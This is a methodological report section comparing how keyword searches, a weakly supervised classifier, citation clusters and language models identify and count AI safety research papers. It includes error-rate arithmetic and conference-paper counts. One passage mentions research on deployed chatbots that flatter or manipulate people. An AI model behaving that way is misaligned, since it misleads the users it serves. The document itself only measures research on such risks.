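Vocabulary also changes, and Aiken and colleagues warn that keyword queries can go stale and take a long time to build and maintain. CSET's list of AI terms, which dates from 2019 and 2020, went out of date quickly. It includes "restricted Boltzmann machine", a type of network that few researchers now use, but not "large language model" or "transformer", the design behind most such models. A recent paper on chatbots would match only if it also used an older phrase such as "natural language processing". Schoeberl and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the list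 current with less work, but the old terms did better than either.

An old list misses new work, so it makes a growing field appear to grow more slowly than it does. A new list can miss older work, which makes growth appear faster. Roytburg and Miller found 510 safety and ethics papers from 2020 and 1,871 from 2024, using terms that include "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection", which are attacks on language models. Researchers in 2020 had little reason to write about either, and the surveys used to build the list were mostly recent. Much of the growth is certainly real, since Silva and Oduro also found rapid growth in safety papers without using keywords, but its size is less certain.

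### Four ways of finding AI papers

Schoeberl and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much the method matters. They compared four ways of identifying papers about AI in general, but did not test any of them on AI safety.

The first method was a keyword search with the English and Chinese lists. The second used fields of study, which are scores for how closely a paper's text resembles a description of each academic field, and counted a paper if AI or machine learning was among its three highest-scoring subfields. The third was a classifier trained on the subject tags that arXiv's contributors and editors give to papers. The fourth used groups of papers linked by citations, and counted every paper in a group if most of them appeared to be about AI.

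They ran all four on about 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards. Since nobody has labelled that corpus by hand, they measured accuracy on arXiv papers, using those papers' tags as the correct answers, and on papers from 13 leading AI conferences.

| Method | Papers found | With a Chinese affiliation | Precision, arXiv | Recall, arXiv | Recall, conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 44% | 79% | 62% | 50% |
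| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 41% | 80% | 64% | 44% |
| arXiv-trained classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Citation groups | 1.73 million | 35% | 89% | 72% | 76% |

Three of the totals are close, but they count different sets of papers. Together, the four methods selected about 5 million different papers. Two or more methods agreed on 2.6 million of these, and all four agreed on only about 595,000, or 12%. Of the papers that keyword search found, 28% appeared in no other method's results. Two studies with similar totals could therefore have counted largely different papers.

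The choice of method also changed the comparison between countries. The American share was 13% or 14% with every method, while China's ranged from 35% to 44%. Language probably explains part of this, because the keyword search included Chinese terms, whereas the classifier worked only on English text.

Keyword search missed half of the conference papers in the accuracy tests. On arXiv, it found 62% of the relevant papers (recall), and 79% of the papers it selected were relevant (precision). It would therefore undercount AI papers on arXiv by about 22%, compared with about 2% for the classifier. The tests somewhat favour the classifier, because it learned from arXiv tags and its training data included many of the conference papers. A method also shouldn't select every conference paper. For example, the classifier seems right to leave out a study of an anonymous online marketplace.

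Keyword searches for AI safety would probably do worse than these figures. "Safety" and "alignment" each have several meanings, while "convolutional neural network" has only one, and safety papers are also far rarer.

### Where keyword lists still work well

Keywords work much better when the terms are distinctive and the subject is common. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) used broad lists of AI terms to search software engineering papers and found 2,009 candidates. The researchers checked each one and rejected only 67 as false positives, plus three that weren't papers. AI papers made up about 40% of all the papers searched, and terms for machine learning methods seldom mean anything else. Precision was therefore high, but recall is unknown because the researchers didn't check the unmatched papers in the same way.

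In safety research, a keyword list works best as a coarse first filter, after which a person or a language model makes the final decision. ETO instead uses keywords as some of the imperfect rules from which it trains a classifier.

The main strength of a keyword list is that anyone can read it. A critic can see that *Mind the Gap!* counts "validation" as a safety term, remove it, rerun the search and report how the count changes. That is much harder with a trained model, which has millions of internal numbers. But critics can check a keyword list this way only if the researchers publish all of it. The appendix to *Mind the Gap!* prints 81 safety terms and 82 ethics terms, while the text reports 114 and 102. The missing terms may be spelling variants, and Roytburg and Miller have since released their code and filtered data, so other researchers can check.

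## How do trained classifiers and citation clusters select papers?

A trained classifier learns from papers that already have labels instead of relying on keywords a person chose in advance, so it can flag a paper that contains none of the obvious terms. For example, if a paper on adversarial examples never uses that phrase but mentions tiny perturbations and misclassified images, a classifier trained on many similar papers may still recognise it. Nobody had a large collection of papers labelled by whether they were AI safety research, so ETO had to create one, and it labelled most of the papers with rules instead of people.

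### A first model finds the AI papers

ETO counts a paper as safety research only if one model labels it as AI research and a second model labels it as safety research.

The first model learned from arXiv's subject tags. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) developed this approach in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* to avoid having to define AI themselves. Experts find AI hard to define, and when the publisher Elsevier asked outside specialists for a common set of AI keywords, they could not agree on one. The tags reflect what researchers in the field currently regard as AI. Dunham and colleagues treated a paper as AI research if it had at least one of six tags: artificial intelligence, language processing, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems or robotics.

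The current version starts from SPECTER, a language model already trained on scientific papers and the citations between them. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) trained it further on the titles and abstracts of about 1.09 million arXiv papers, of which 173,292 had an AI tag. This is the arXiv-trained classifier that did best in the comparison of four methods for finding AI papers. It labelled 73% of papers from 13 leading AI conferences as AI. The rate was 88% at AAAI, a general AI conference, but only 21% at WWW, a web conference where not every paper is about AI.

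Papers that the first model rejects never reach the second, and their safety field is blank in ETO's published labels for OpenAlex. Papers on the social side of AI are probably most at risk of being wrongly rejected, because any arXiv paper without one of the six tags was used as a training example of non-AI research. A fairness paper filed only under Computers and Society would have trained the model to reject similar papers. Schoeberl and colleagues list a few conference papers that the model missed, including one on correcting for selection bias in statistical inference and one on releasing data for data mining without exposing individuals.

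### 2,806 labelled papers and 83 rules

To train the second model, ETO first collected papers that might concern safety. Some came from the AI papers in its corpus, others from recent conferences, workshops and online repositories with a connection to safety. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and labelled each one as safety research or not, using ETO's written definition. (On a subset that other researchers labelled independently, the two labels matched 75% of the time.)

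That is a small number of examples for a model that has to judge millions of papers. ETO therefore added 15,000 unlabelled AI papers and used weak supervision, which means training a classifier on labels produced by many imperfect rules instead of by people. It divided the 17,806 papers into three sets:

- **Development (15%)**, for writing and testing the rules
- **Validation (15%)**, for measuring the finished classifier's accuracy
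- **Training (70%)**, for the classifier to learn from

The rules are called labelling functions. Each one either votes for a paper's label or abstains. A made-up example is "if the abstract contains 'adversarial attack', vote safety; otherwise abstain". ETO's developers settled on 83 of them. Sixty-nine check for keywords, text patterns or date ranges in a paper's title, abstract, venue or year. The other 14 use groups of papers with similar wording. To form these groups, the developers converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and trained a simple model to divide the papers using these lists. The software suggested some of the rules. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on the development set.

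ETO reports that 99% of the development papers got a vote from at least one of the 83 rules. It calls this share *coverage*, a term that *Cheap Learning* (2024), which applies weak supervision to social science data, defines for a single rule. The rules disagreed on 10.5% of papers (the *conflict* rate), and each paper got an average of 5.329 votes (the label *density*). Rules can conflict only if some of them vote against safety, and the high coverage suggests that many do.

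A paper's year is useful evidence because recent papers are more likely to be about safety. But the date rules call for some caution, because if they make a classifier more likely to label recent papers as safety papers, part of the growth it finds will come from the rules themselves. If the final model uses only the text, the year can affect it only through words common in recent papers, and the effect is probably small.

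### How imperfect votes become labels

Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, introduced software that estimates how accurate each rule is and weights its votes accordingly. A simple majority vote would count a poor rule's votes as much as a good one's. The software can estimate accuracy without any correct labels, using only how often the rules agree with one another. ETO used Snorkel Flow, a platform for this kind of weak supervision.

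A simplified case with three rules, A, B and C, shows how this is possible. Suppose each rule votes on every paper, is right more often than wrong, is equally accurate on safety papers and other papers, and makes its mistakes independently of the others. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, so for A and B:

agreement = (accuracy of A × accuracy of B) + (error rate of A × error rate of B)

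Let a rule's *edge* be twice its accuracy minus 1, so that a coin flip has an edge of 0 and a perfect rule has an edge of 1. The equation then becomes:

2 × agreement − 1 = edge of A × edge of B

Now suppose A and B agree on 74% of papers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three products of edges are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves the square of A's edge:

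0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64

A's edge is therefore 0.8 and its accuracy 90%. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

These accuracies determine the label. If B and C vote "safety" and A votes "not safety", a majority vote would call it a safety paper. But the probability that B and C are both right and A is wrong is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.056, while the probability that A is right and B and C are both wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.054. If safety papers and other papers are equally common, the paper has a 51% chance of being about safety. The software passes this probability to the classifier, so the paper influences training less than one on which all three rules agree.

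The calculation is unreliable if the rules make the same mistakes. A rule that searches for "adversarial attack" and one that searches for "adversarial example" will often agree because they match the same papers, including the same irrelevant ones, and the software could count their agreement as evidence of accuracy. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) notes that in practice, rules often depend on one another in this way, and that some methods for combining votes ignore the problem. Snorkel tries to detect such dependencies and correct for them. ETO's low conflict rate could therefore mean that the rules are accurate or that many of them search for the same thing.

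Some evidence suggests that weak supervision works well on other tasks. In Ratner and colleagues' user study, specialists built models 2.8 times faster by writing rules than by spending seven hours labelling data by hand, and the models performed 45.5% better on average. On four public datasets, models trained on rules came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. Rules still need care. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) calls typical labelling functions inexpensive and "often highly unreliable".

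ETO's last step was to train a logistic regression on the weak labels. This simple classifier gives each feature of a paper a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability that the paper is about safety. It needs the rules only for training, and can then use clues that no rule mentions, as long as they often appear in papers that the rules labelled as safety.

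### Correcting the count of 45,000

ETO's classifier had a precision of 73.1%, a recall of 79.8% and an F1 of 76.3% on validation papers that staff had labelled as safety research or not. So about one in four of the papers it flagged were not safety research, and it missed about one in five safety papers.

ETO counted about 45,000 safety papers from 2018 to 2023. If the classifier is as accurate on the whole corpus as it was in validation, the true number is:

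true count = labelled count × precision ÷ recall

45,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 41,200

About 32,900 of the 45,000 papers would be safety papers and 12,100 would not, and the classifier would have missed another 8,300 safety papers. These errors would mostly cancel out, leaving the published total about 9% too high.

This correction covers only the second model. The first model's recall on arXiv was 87%. If its recall on safety papers is the same, 13% of them never reach the second model. Dividing 41,200 by 0.87 to account for them gives about 47,400, so the published total would be slightly too low instead of too high.

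The validation set was also fairly small. If ETO divided its labelled papers evenly among the three sets, it measured accuracy on about 420 papers, and chance alone could move the corrected count by roughly 5,000 papers in either direction.

### Why the precision may not hold

A larger problem is that safety papers were far more common among the validation papers than in AI research generally, because ETO looked for papers that might concern safety when choosing what to label. ETO also reports an F1 of 82.5% averaged over the two classes. Since F1 for the safety papers was 76.3%, F1 for the rest must have been 88.7%. Together with the precision and recall, these figures imply that about 31% of the labelled validation papers were safety papers, and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the others.

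That 13% is the false-positive rate, and it cannot hold across the full corpus. The 45,000 papers that ETO flagged are about 2% of all AI papers, so the corpus has roughly 2.25 million papers. Wrongly flagging 13% of those would produce nearly 300,000 false positives, more than six times the number ETO flagged. The false-positive rate across the full corpus must be 2% or less.

A much lower error rate is plausible. Many of the non-safety papers that staff labelled were probably ones that resemble safety papers, such as a paper on using AI to detect fraud. Most AI papers don't, and a classifier should easily reject one on predicting crop yields. But precision could still be poor. There are about 50 times as many AI papers as flagged ones, so even a tiny error rate adds many wrong papers to the count.

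The flagged share of the corpus has two parts, correct flags and false positives:

flagged share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

With a flagged share of 2% and a recall of 79.8%, the results are:

| False-positive rate | True share of AI papers | Precision | True safety papers |
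|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 100% | 56,400 |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 76% | 42,600 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 51% | 28,600 |
| 1.5% | 0.6% | 26% | 14,400 |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The same published total is therefore compatible with any number of safety papers from zero to 56,400. Neither extreme is realistic, because ETO acknowledges that the model sometimes produces false positives, which rules out the top row, and plenty of safety papers certainly exist. The middle rows are harder to choose between. The validation precision of 73.1% would hold across the corpus only if the false-positive rate were about 0.55%, or one in every 180 papers that aren't about safety. The validation result doesn't show whether the rate is that low. If it were 1%, almost half of the flagged papers would not be about safety.

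Recall could differ too, because the subject is probably clearer in papers from safety workshops than in safety papers from, say, a transport journal, so the classifier may miss more of the latter. With a recall of 60%, the highest possible true share would be 3.3% instead of 2.5%. The labelled examples also predate most of the research on AI agents built from language models, because ETO added its safety labels in May 2023 and has listed no retraining in its change log since then.

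False positives also affect the growth rate. If the classifier wrongly flags a constant share of AI papers, the number of false positives grows at the same rate as AI research as a whole. If real safety research grew faster than the rest of AI, ETO's figure of 312% growth from 2018 to 2023 would then understate its growth.

Outsiders can check the precision fairly easily, because ETO publishes its label for each OpenAlex paper. Reading a random sample of 400 flagged papers would be enough to estimate the precision to within about five percentage points. Checking recall would take far longer, because if the validation figures are right, only about one in 265 of the unflagged AI papers is a missed safety paper.

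### Before the classifier: grouping papers by citation

Before ETO published these counts, a 2022 brief by Toner and Acharya at its parent organisation, CSET, had looked for safety research using CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters by their citations. Papers that cite one another, or are linked through many of the same papers, tend to fall in the same cluster, whatever words they use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) still lists the brief among the important papers on classifying AI research, but the brief's counts describe the field before the chatbot boom.

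The brief looked for three kinds of research: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Toner and Acharya narrowed down the clusters in four steps:

1. They chose keywords for each kind of research.
2. They listed every cluster in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. This gave 42 clusters.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers from each cluster, mainly the most cited and the best connected, and dropped clusters that were mostly about something else. This left 13.
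4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster, and dropped any in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers in total.

Step 3 was necessary because the keywords brought in some odd subjects. One of the robustness keywords was "error correction", which probably explains why the list included research on spelling correction.

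These are the eight clusters:

| Area | Main contents of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making neural networks easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
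| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour or feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The estimates have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Where the table gives two figures, the first comes from the main text of the brief and the second from its appendix. Weighted by cluster size, the estimates give a total of about 12,400 to 12,700 relevant papers, a precision of 81% to 84%. Toner and Acharya measured relevance in random samples of the same papers they counted, so their estimates avoid the base-rate problem in ETO's validation figures. Their definition differs from ETO's, but the clusters also make the lowest rows of the earlier table unlikely. The robustness and interpretability clusters alone held nearly 10,000 relevant papers,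 and the brief came out before the end of the period covered by ETO's figure of 45,000.

### What the clusters swept in and missed

A cluster count includes all of a cluster's papers or none of them, so the count for the eight clusters included about 2,500 to 2,800 irrelevant papers. One of the robustness clusters, for instance, includes some work on using AI for cybersecurity.

The reward learning clusters are the most doubtful inclusions. Many of their papers are about robots that watch a person do something and then copy it. Toner and Acharya called including this work borderline, because much of it did not seem to aim at giving machines a better understanding of what people want. They suspected that many of the researchers simply wanted to build more responsive robots. The largest of these clusters makes up 15% of the total, so this decision could noticeably change the count.

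The same all-or-nothing rule leaves out relevant papers in clusters on other subjects. The five clusters dropped in the last step held about 530 relevant papers, by the brief's estimates. One was mainly about language processing but included research on how neural networks represent language, which can help people understand the models. Another was about data visualisation, but 28% of its papers were on interpretability.

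Far more safety papers could be scattered across the rest of AI research. A paper on reward learning that uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, might mostly cite other papers on that technique and so fall into a general cluster on it. Toner and Acharya found nearly 2,000 clusters made up mainly of AI papers, containing more than 1.9 million papers in total. If one in 200 papers outside the eight clusters were relevant, the count would have missed over 9,000.

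The best-known omission is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that helped set the field's technical agenda. Citations placed it in a cluster with popular and philosophical books about the future of AI, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Fewer than half of that cluster's 1,268 papers were AI papers, so the cluster failed the second step. Toner and Acharya described the cluster in an appendix but did not add it to the total. They estimated that 41% of its papers were relevant, which would have been just enough to pass the last step.

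Citations have one clear advantage over text because they work across languages. Toner and Acharya repeated their search with Chinese translations of their keywords and found no new clusters. They concluded that Chinese researchers either published their safety work in English or cited enough English papers to end up in the same clusters. At the time, the corpus included China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large database of Chinese journals. ETO has since lost access to some of its Chinese sources, and its safety classifier works only on English text, so its current counts lack this advantage.

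A cluster count is also hard to repeat, because new papers add citations and the map's makers have to regroup the papers from time to time. A major update in August 2021, before the brief came out, replaced all eight clusters, so Toner and Acharya could only point readers to the most similar new ones. Aiken and colleagues note that citation clusters don't neatly match specific topics.

ETO now uses clusters to explore safety research and the classifier to count it. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* used the classifier to count about 30,000 papers from 2017 to 2022, then searched a newer version of the map for prominent, fast-growing clusters. Their themes included data poisoning and explainable machine learning, much like the clusters in the 2022 brief, but also algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which the brief's search was not designed to find.

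## How do large language models sort papers?

ETO needed 2,806 labelled papers and 83 rules to train its safety classifier. A large language model can sort papers without any training examples, because the researcher can put the written definition in the prompt. This is cheap enough that one person can label thousands of papers.

### A definition, an abstract and a forced choice

A program sends the model one paper at a time. Each prompt contains the paper's title and abstract, along with a rubric that defines the categories and gives rules for hard cases. The model has to choose exactly one category and usually has to give a short reason.

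*IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of whether language models share researchers' taste in problems, prints a prompt of this kind. The model must judge each paper by its main contribution and reject any that mentions the research area only in passing or uses that area's tools for another goal. If there is no abstract, the model must judge the paper by its title and lower its confidence. A model following these instructions should reject the crop-monitoring paper that a keyword search for "security" finds.

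A much shortened prompt for AI safety might read:

> Assign this paper to one category by its main contribution. SAFETY: preventing catastrophic harm from highly capable AI. ETHICS: harm to people and groups, such as discrimination. OTHER: everything else. Bias in a language model is ETHICS unless the paper treats it mainly as a frontier risk. Give the category, your confidence and a one-sentence reason.

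If a paper audits a hiring tool that ranks women too low, a model would probably label it "ETHICS" and give as its reason that the paper measures discrimination. The rule about bias makes this case easy. Without that rule, two models could reasonably label the paper differently.

### The count of 55,794 conference papers

The 2026 study that put safety at 8.3% of recent conference papers used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from China, to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model put each paper into one of four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety was to the paper.

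The model labelled 2,328 papers as safety research, or 4.2%:

| Year | Safety share | Labelled safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

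The researchers published their prompts, data and the model's reasons, and they revised the prompt until the results seemed fair by their own criteria. But they report no test against human labels, so the model's precision and recall are unknown.

The table shows that the model flagged 9 of 2,701 papers in 2019, so its false-positive rate that year was at most 0.33%, even if all nine were mistakes. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers flagged in 2026 would be mistakes, so a constant false-positive rate can't explain the growth. The rate may have risen, though, because recent conferences presumably accept many more papers that resemble safety work, such as methods for making a chatbot follow instructions more closely.

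### A cheap screen and a longer prompt

Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, which required detailed labels. They sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences in two stages, first screening out irrelevant papers and then running a detailed prompt on the rest. This cost about 81% less than running the detailed prompt on every paper.

The first prompt instructed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to label any unclear paper as ethics or safety, because the second stage could remove papers kept by mistake but not restore dropped ones. The model kept 8,374 papers, labelling 3,172 as safety and 5,202 as ethics.

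The second prompt, of about 4,100 words, included worked examples of borderline cases. A later version of the model used it to classify the safety or ethics concern as a side note, an equal goal or the main goal of each paper. Removing papers where the concern was a side note left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Papers kept their first-stage class, however. If the later model flagged an ethics paper as belonging under safety, the study recorded this but did not move the paper.

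Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5%) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. About 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

The two studies found similar shares of safety papers. Both found 1.5% in 2023. For 2024, the three-conference study found 4.2% and Silva and Oduro found 4.0%. For 2025, the figures were 6.1% and 6.4%. This is some evidence that the trend doesn't depend on the details of either prompt. But both studies used DeepSeek models and very similar definitions, so they could easily share mistakes.

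They agree much less on what the safety papers are about:

| Subdomain | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising very capable models) | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
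| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Control (limiting what an untrustworthy model can do) | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave for study) | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no such category | 91 |
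| Auditing and third-party evaluation | no such category | 13 |

Some of the differences come from the years covered, since 43% of the papers in the first column date from 2026. The categories probably explain others, because when a model must choose one label, the count for a subject depends partly on which other labels are available. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up 25% of the safety papers in both studies, but one study divides these papers almost evenly between the two categories while the other puts three-quarters in red-teaming. Silva and Oduro also found far fewer dangerous-capability evaluations, perhaps because their prompt offered two other evaluation categories.

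### Checking the labels

Silva and Oduro tested their labels by giving Gemma 4, a model from a different family, samples of the papers with the same prompts. In the first stage, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time. In the second, they agreed on whether a paper's concern was more than a side note 85% of the time.

Most papers passed the second test, so the models would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

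kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.89 for the first decision but only 0.46 for the second, where Gwet's AC1, an alternative less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.79. With 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.46, chance agreement on the second decision must have been about 72%. If the original model passed 77% of the sampled papers, the same share as it passed overall, Gemma must have passed about 91%. Using Gemma for this step would then have increased the number of confirmed papers by nearly a fifth.

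One of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and mostly supported the lower count, agreeing with the original model in 29 of 34 cases on the second decision. On the first decision, the researcher agreed with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases. In all 18, the screen had kept a paper that the researcher would have dropped, as expected from a screen designed to keep doubtful papers.

Across all the labels checked, the reviewer agreed with the original model in 96 of 131 disputes, or 73%. This figure doesn't measure the original model's accuracy, because nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed. Both models also received the same prompts, so a badly worded rule could have caused the same errors in both.

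A better test would include papers chosen regardless of whether two models agree about them. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) describes such a test for an easier question, whether a paper is about biology. Three researchers labelled 150 papers that a language model had accepted and 150 that it had rejected, without seeing its answers. They agreed with 95% of the acceptances and 89% of the rejections.

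A sample of 150 rejected papers would be too small to estimate how many AI safety papers a study missed. If 1% of the 53,466 papers that the three-conference study left out of its safety class were about safety, the study would have missed about 535 papers, but a sample of 150 would typically contain only one or two of them.

A hand-labelled sample can also help correct the final figures. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Flash sort 112,303 records to find papers that test language models. Two people independently coded a sample, and the researchers used the final set of 231 papers to measure how often the model made each kind of mistake. They then used these error rates to correct their estimate of how many abstracts make claims about AI in general after testing particular models. A language model working under one researcher's direction settled disagreements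 between the two coders, so the labels used to check the model were not entirely human.

### Keywords first, then a model

The AI Disclosures Project, part of the Social Science Research Council, built a dataset to compare research from five AI companies and six American universities. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, the project narrowed 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 to 1,178 (12%) on "safety and reliability".

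A keyword search first removed about half of the papers. Its 23 terms included "risk", "control" and "evaluation", but not "deception" or "hallucination", so it could have removed a paper on either subject that used none of the listed terms. An OpenAI model then rejected most of the remaining papers and assigned each one it kept to one of eight categories, with a written justification. The project's description of the method names this model as o3-mini in one place and o4-mini in another, which makes the work harder to repeat. The project's appendix on classification mentions no check against human labels.

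The 12% share isn't comparable with the conference figures because the corpus contained only generative AI papers from leading institutions and the definition was broad. Its testing category, for example, included performance benchmarking, so a test of how well a chatbot answers science questions might count.

The single-category rule also affected the count of papers on one of the project's main subjects, risks that appear once products are in use, such as chatbots that flatter or manipulate people. The researchers argue that companies neglect these risks. They had a category for them, but the model put several papers on flattery and persuasion under alignment and other headings. The researchers listed those papers separately, but the category's total is still too low.

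### Clear categories and fuzzy ones

Aiken and colleagues sorted papers using two prompts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They first asked the model for a one-sentence summary of the paper's motivation, problem and methods. They then asked it whether the summary described language model development, chip design and fabrication, or neither. For papers on developing large language models, they reported a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 1.0.

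The perfect recall may rest on very few papers. Aiken and colleagues measured it on a random sample whose size they don't report, and fewer than one in a thousand papers in their corpus is about developing language models. The result also may not carry over to other subjects, since with the same two prompts the model found only 73% of the papers on chip design.

AI safety is probably harder than either. Researchers who train a language model nearly always say so in their paper, whereas a paper on robustness may count as safety research because of its purpose, which the abstract may not state and a one-sentence summary could easily omit. People also disagree about the category. ETO found no authoritative definition, and its labels matched other researchers' only 75% of the time.

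Tests in other fields suggest that models do worse on questions that people find hard. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model with two experts on 96 papers. The model agreed with the experts 98% to 99% of the time on whether a paper's code was public. The experts agreed with each other 85% of the time on whether a paper cited its data, while the model agreed with one expert 75% of the time and with the other 79% of the time.

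*Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 on 536 papers. The models matched human answers to single-choice questions 81% and 84% of the time, respectively. When asked which main disciplines a paper belonged to, their accuracy fell below 60%, and they gave the same answer for only 67% of papers. Deciding whether a paper belongs to AI safety is a similar task, so models may do poorly at it too.

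Safety papers are also rare, which makes sorting harder. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a medical review in which GPT-5 accepted 91% of relevant papers and rejected 92% of irrelevant ones. With the same error rates in a corpus where 4% of papers were about safety, it would wrongly flag about two papers for every one it flagged correctly.

### Changing the wording or the model

Prompts that mean the same thing can produce different labels. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging a prompt's clauses changed the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, though replacing words with synonyms made little difference. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) also reports substantial disagreement between equivalent prompts. Changes that large are unlikely in a count of safety papers, since most machine learning papers plainly have nothing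 to do with safety. But if safety papers make up 4% of a corpus, a change of one percentage point alters their count by a quarter.

Borderline papers are the most likely to change category. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 64 prompts on each text and found that the labels generally varied more when people disagreed about the text too. Its measure of variation, Gini impurity, is simple for a yes-or-no label:

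impurity = 2 × share of prompts answering yes × share answering no

If 48 of the 64 prompts produce the label "safety research" for a paper, the impurity is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.375. It is 0 when all the prompts produce the same label and 0.5 when they split evenly. Researchers could use the impurity to decide which papers to read themselves, although a label can be wrong even when all 64 prompts produce it.

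Neither of the two conference studies reports testing a reworded prompt, though such a test needn't take much work. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used a language model to paraphrase its prompts, so that each task had at least five versions.

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Silva and Oduro ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in the output, so a few borderline papers might change class if they repeated the study. Gringras and Salahshoor set the temperature to 0, which removes most of that randomness.

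Researchers may switch models partway through sorting to save money. The database described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 8,000 papers that cited at least three known safety papers, and Claude kept about 3,000. Its creator began with Opus 4.6 and switched to the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, which did about 70% of the work. If the two models treat borderline papers differently, a paper's inclusion could depend on when it was sorted. Changing the prompt can have the same effect. The developer of *The Guardrail*, a website that uses a model to sort new safety papers, acknowledges false positives and negatives and is still revising the prompts.

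### What readers can check

All these prompts rely heavily on abstracts, which can leave out a lot. Among papers that tested models with a reasoning mode, Gringras and Salahshoor found that 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether the mode was on, compared with 21.2% of full texts. Abstracts are much more likely to mention a paper's subject than a technical setting, so omissions should affect safety counts far less. Still, if researchers explain only in the introduction that their robustness method is meant to prevent catastrophic misuse, a model reading the abstract may classify the paper under reliability.

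When a study publishes the model's reasons, readers can easily spot some errors. The website of the three-conference study shows the model's reason for each of the 2,328 papers it labelled as safety research. If the reason given for a paper were that it made road junctions safer, a reader would know that the model had misapplied the definition. But the website lists only these papers, so readers can't use it to find safety papers that the model missed.

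A model can also write a convincing reason for a wrong label, and a quotation is easier to verify than a reason. Before labelling how a paper dealt with race, Silva and Oduro's model had to copy the shortest phrase in the abstract that showed this. A simple program can check that the phrase is in the abstract, and a reader can judge whether it supports the label.

Readers sometimes make these checks. One specialist looked through the GPT-4o labels published with *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reported two papers wrongly labelled as interpretability, and noticed that about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work was missing. The researchers replied that they had already corrected the model's labels by hand in their final version. Most of the missing papers were never given to the model, because the researchers' searches of arXiv titles and company websites had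 not found them.

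## How do people code papers by hand, and how often do they agree?

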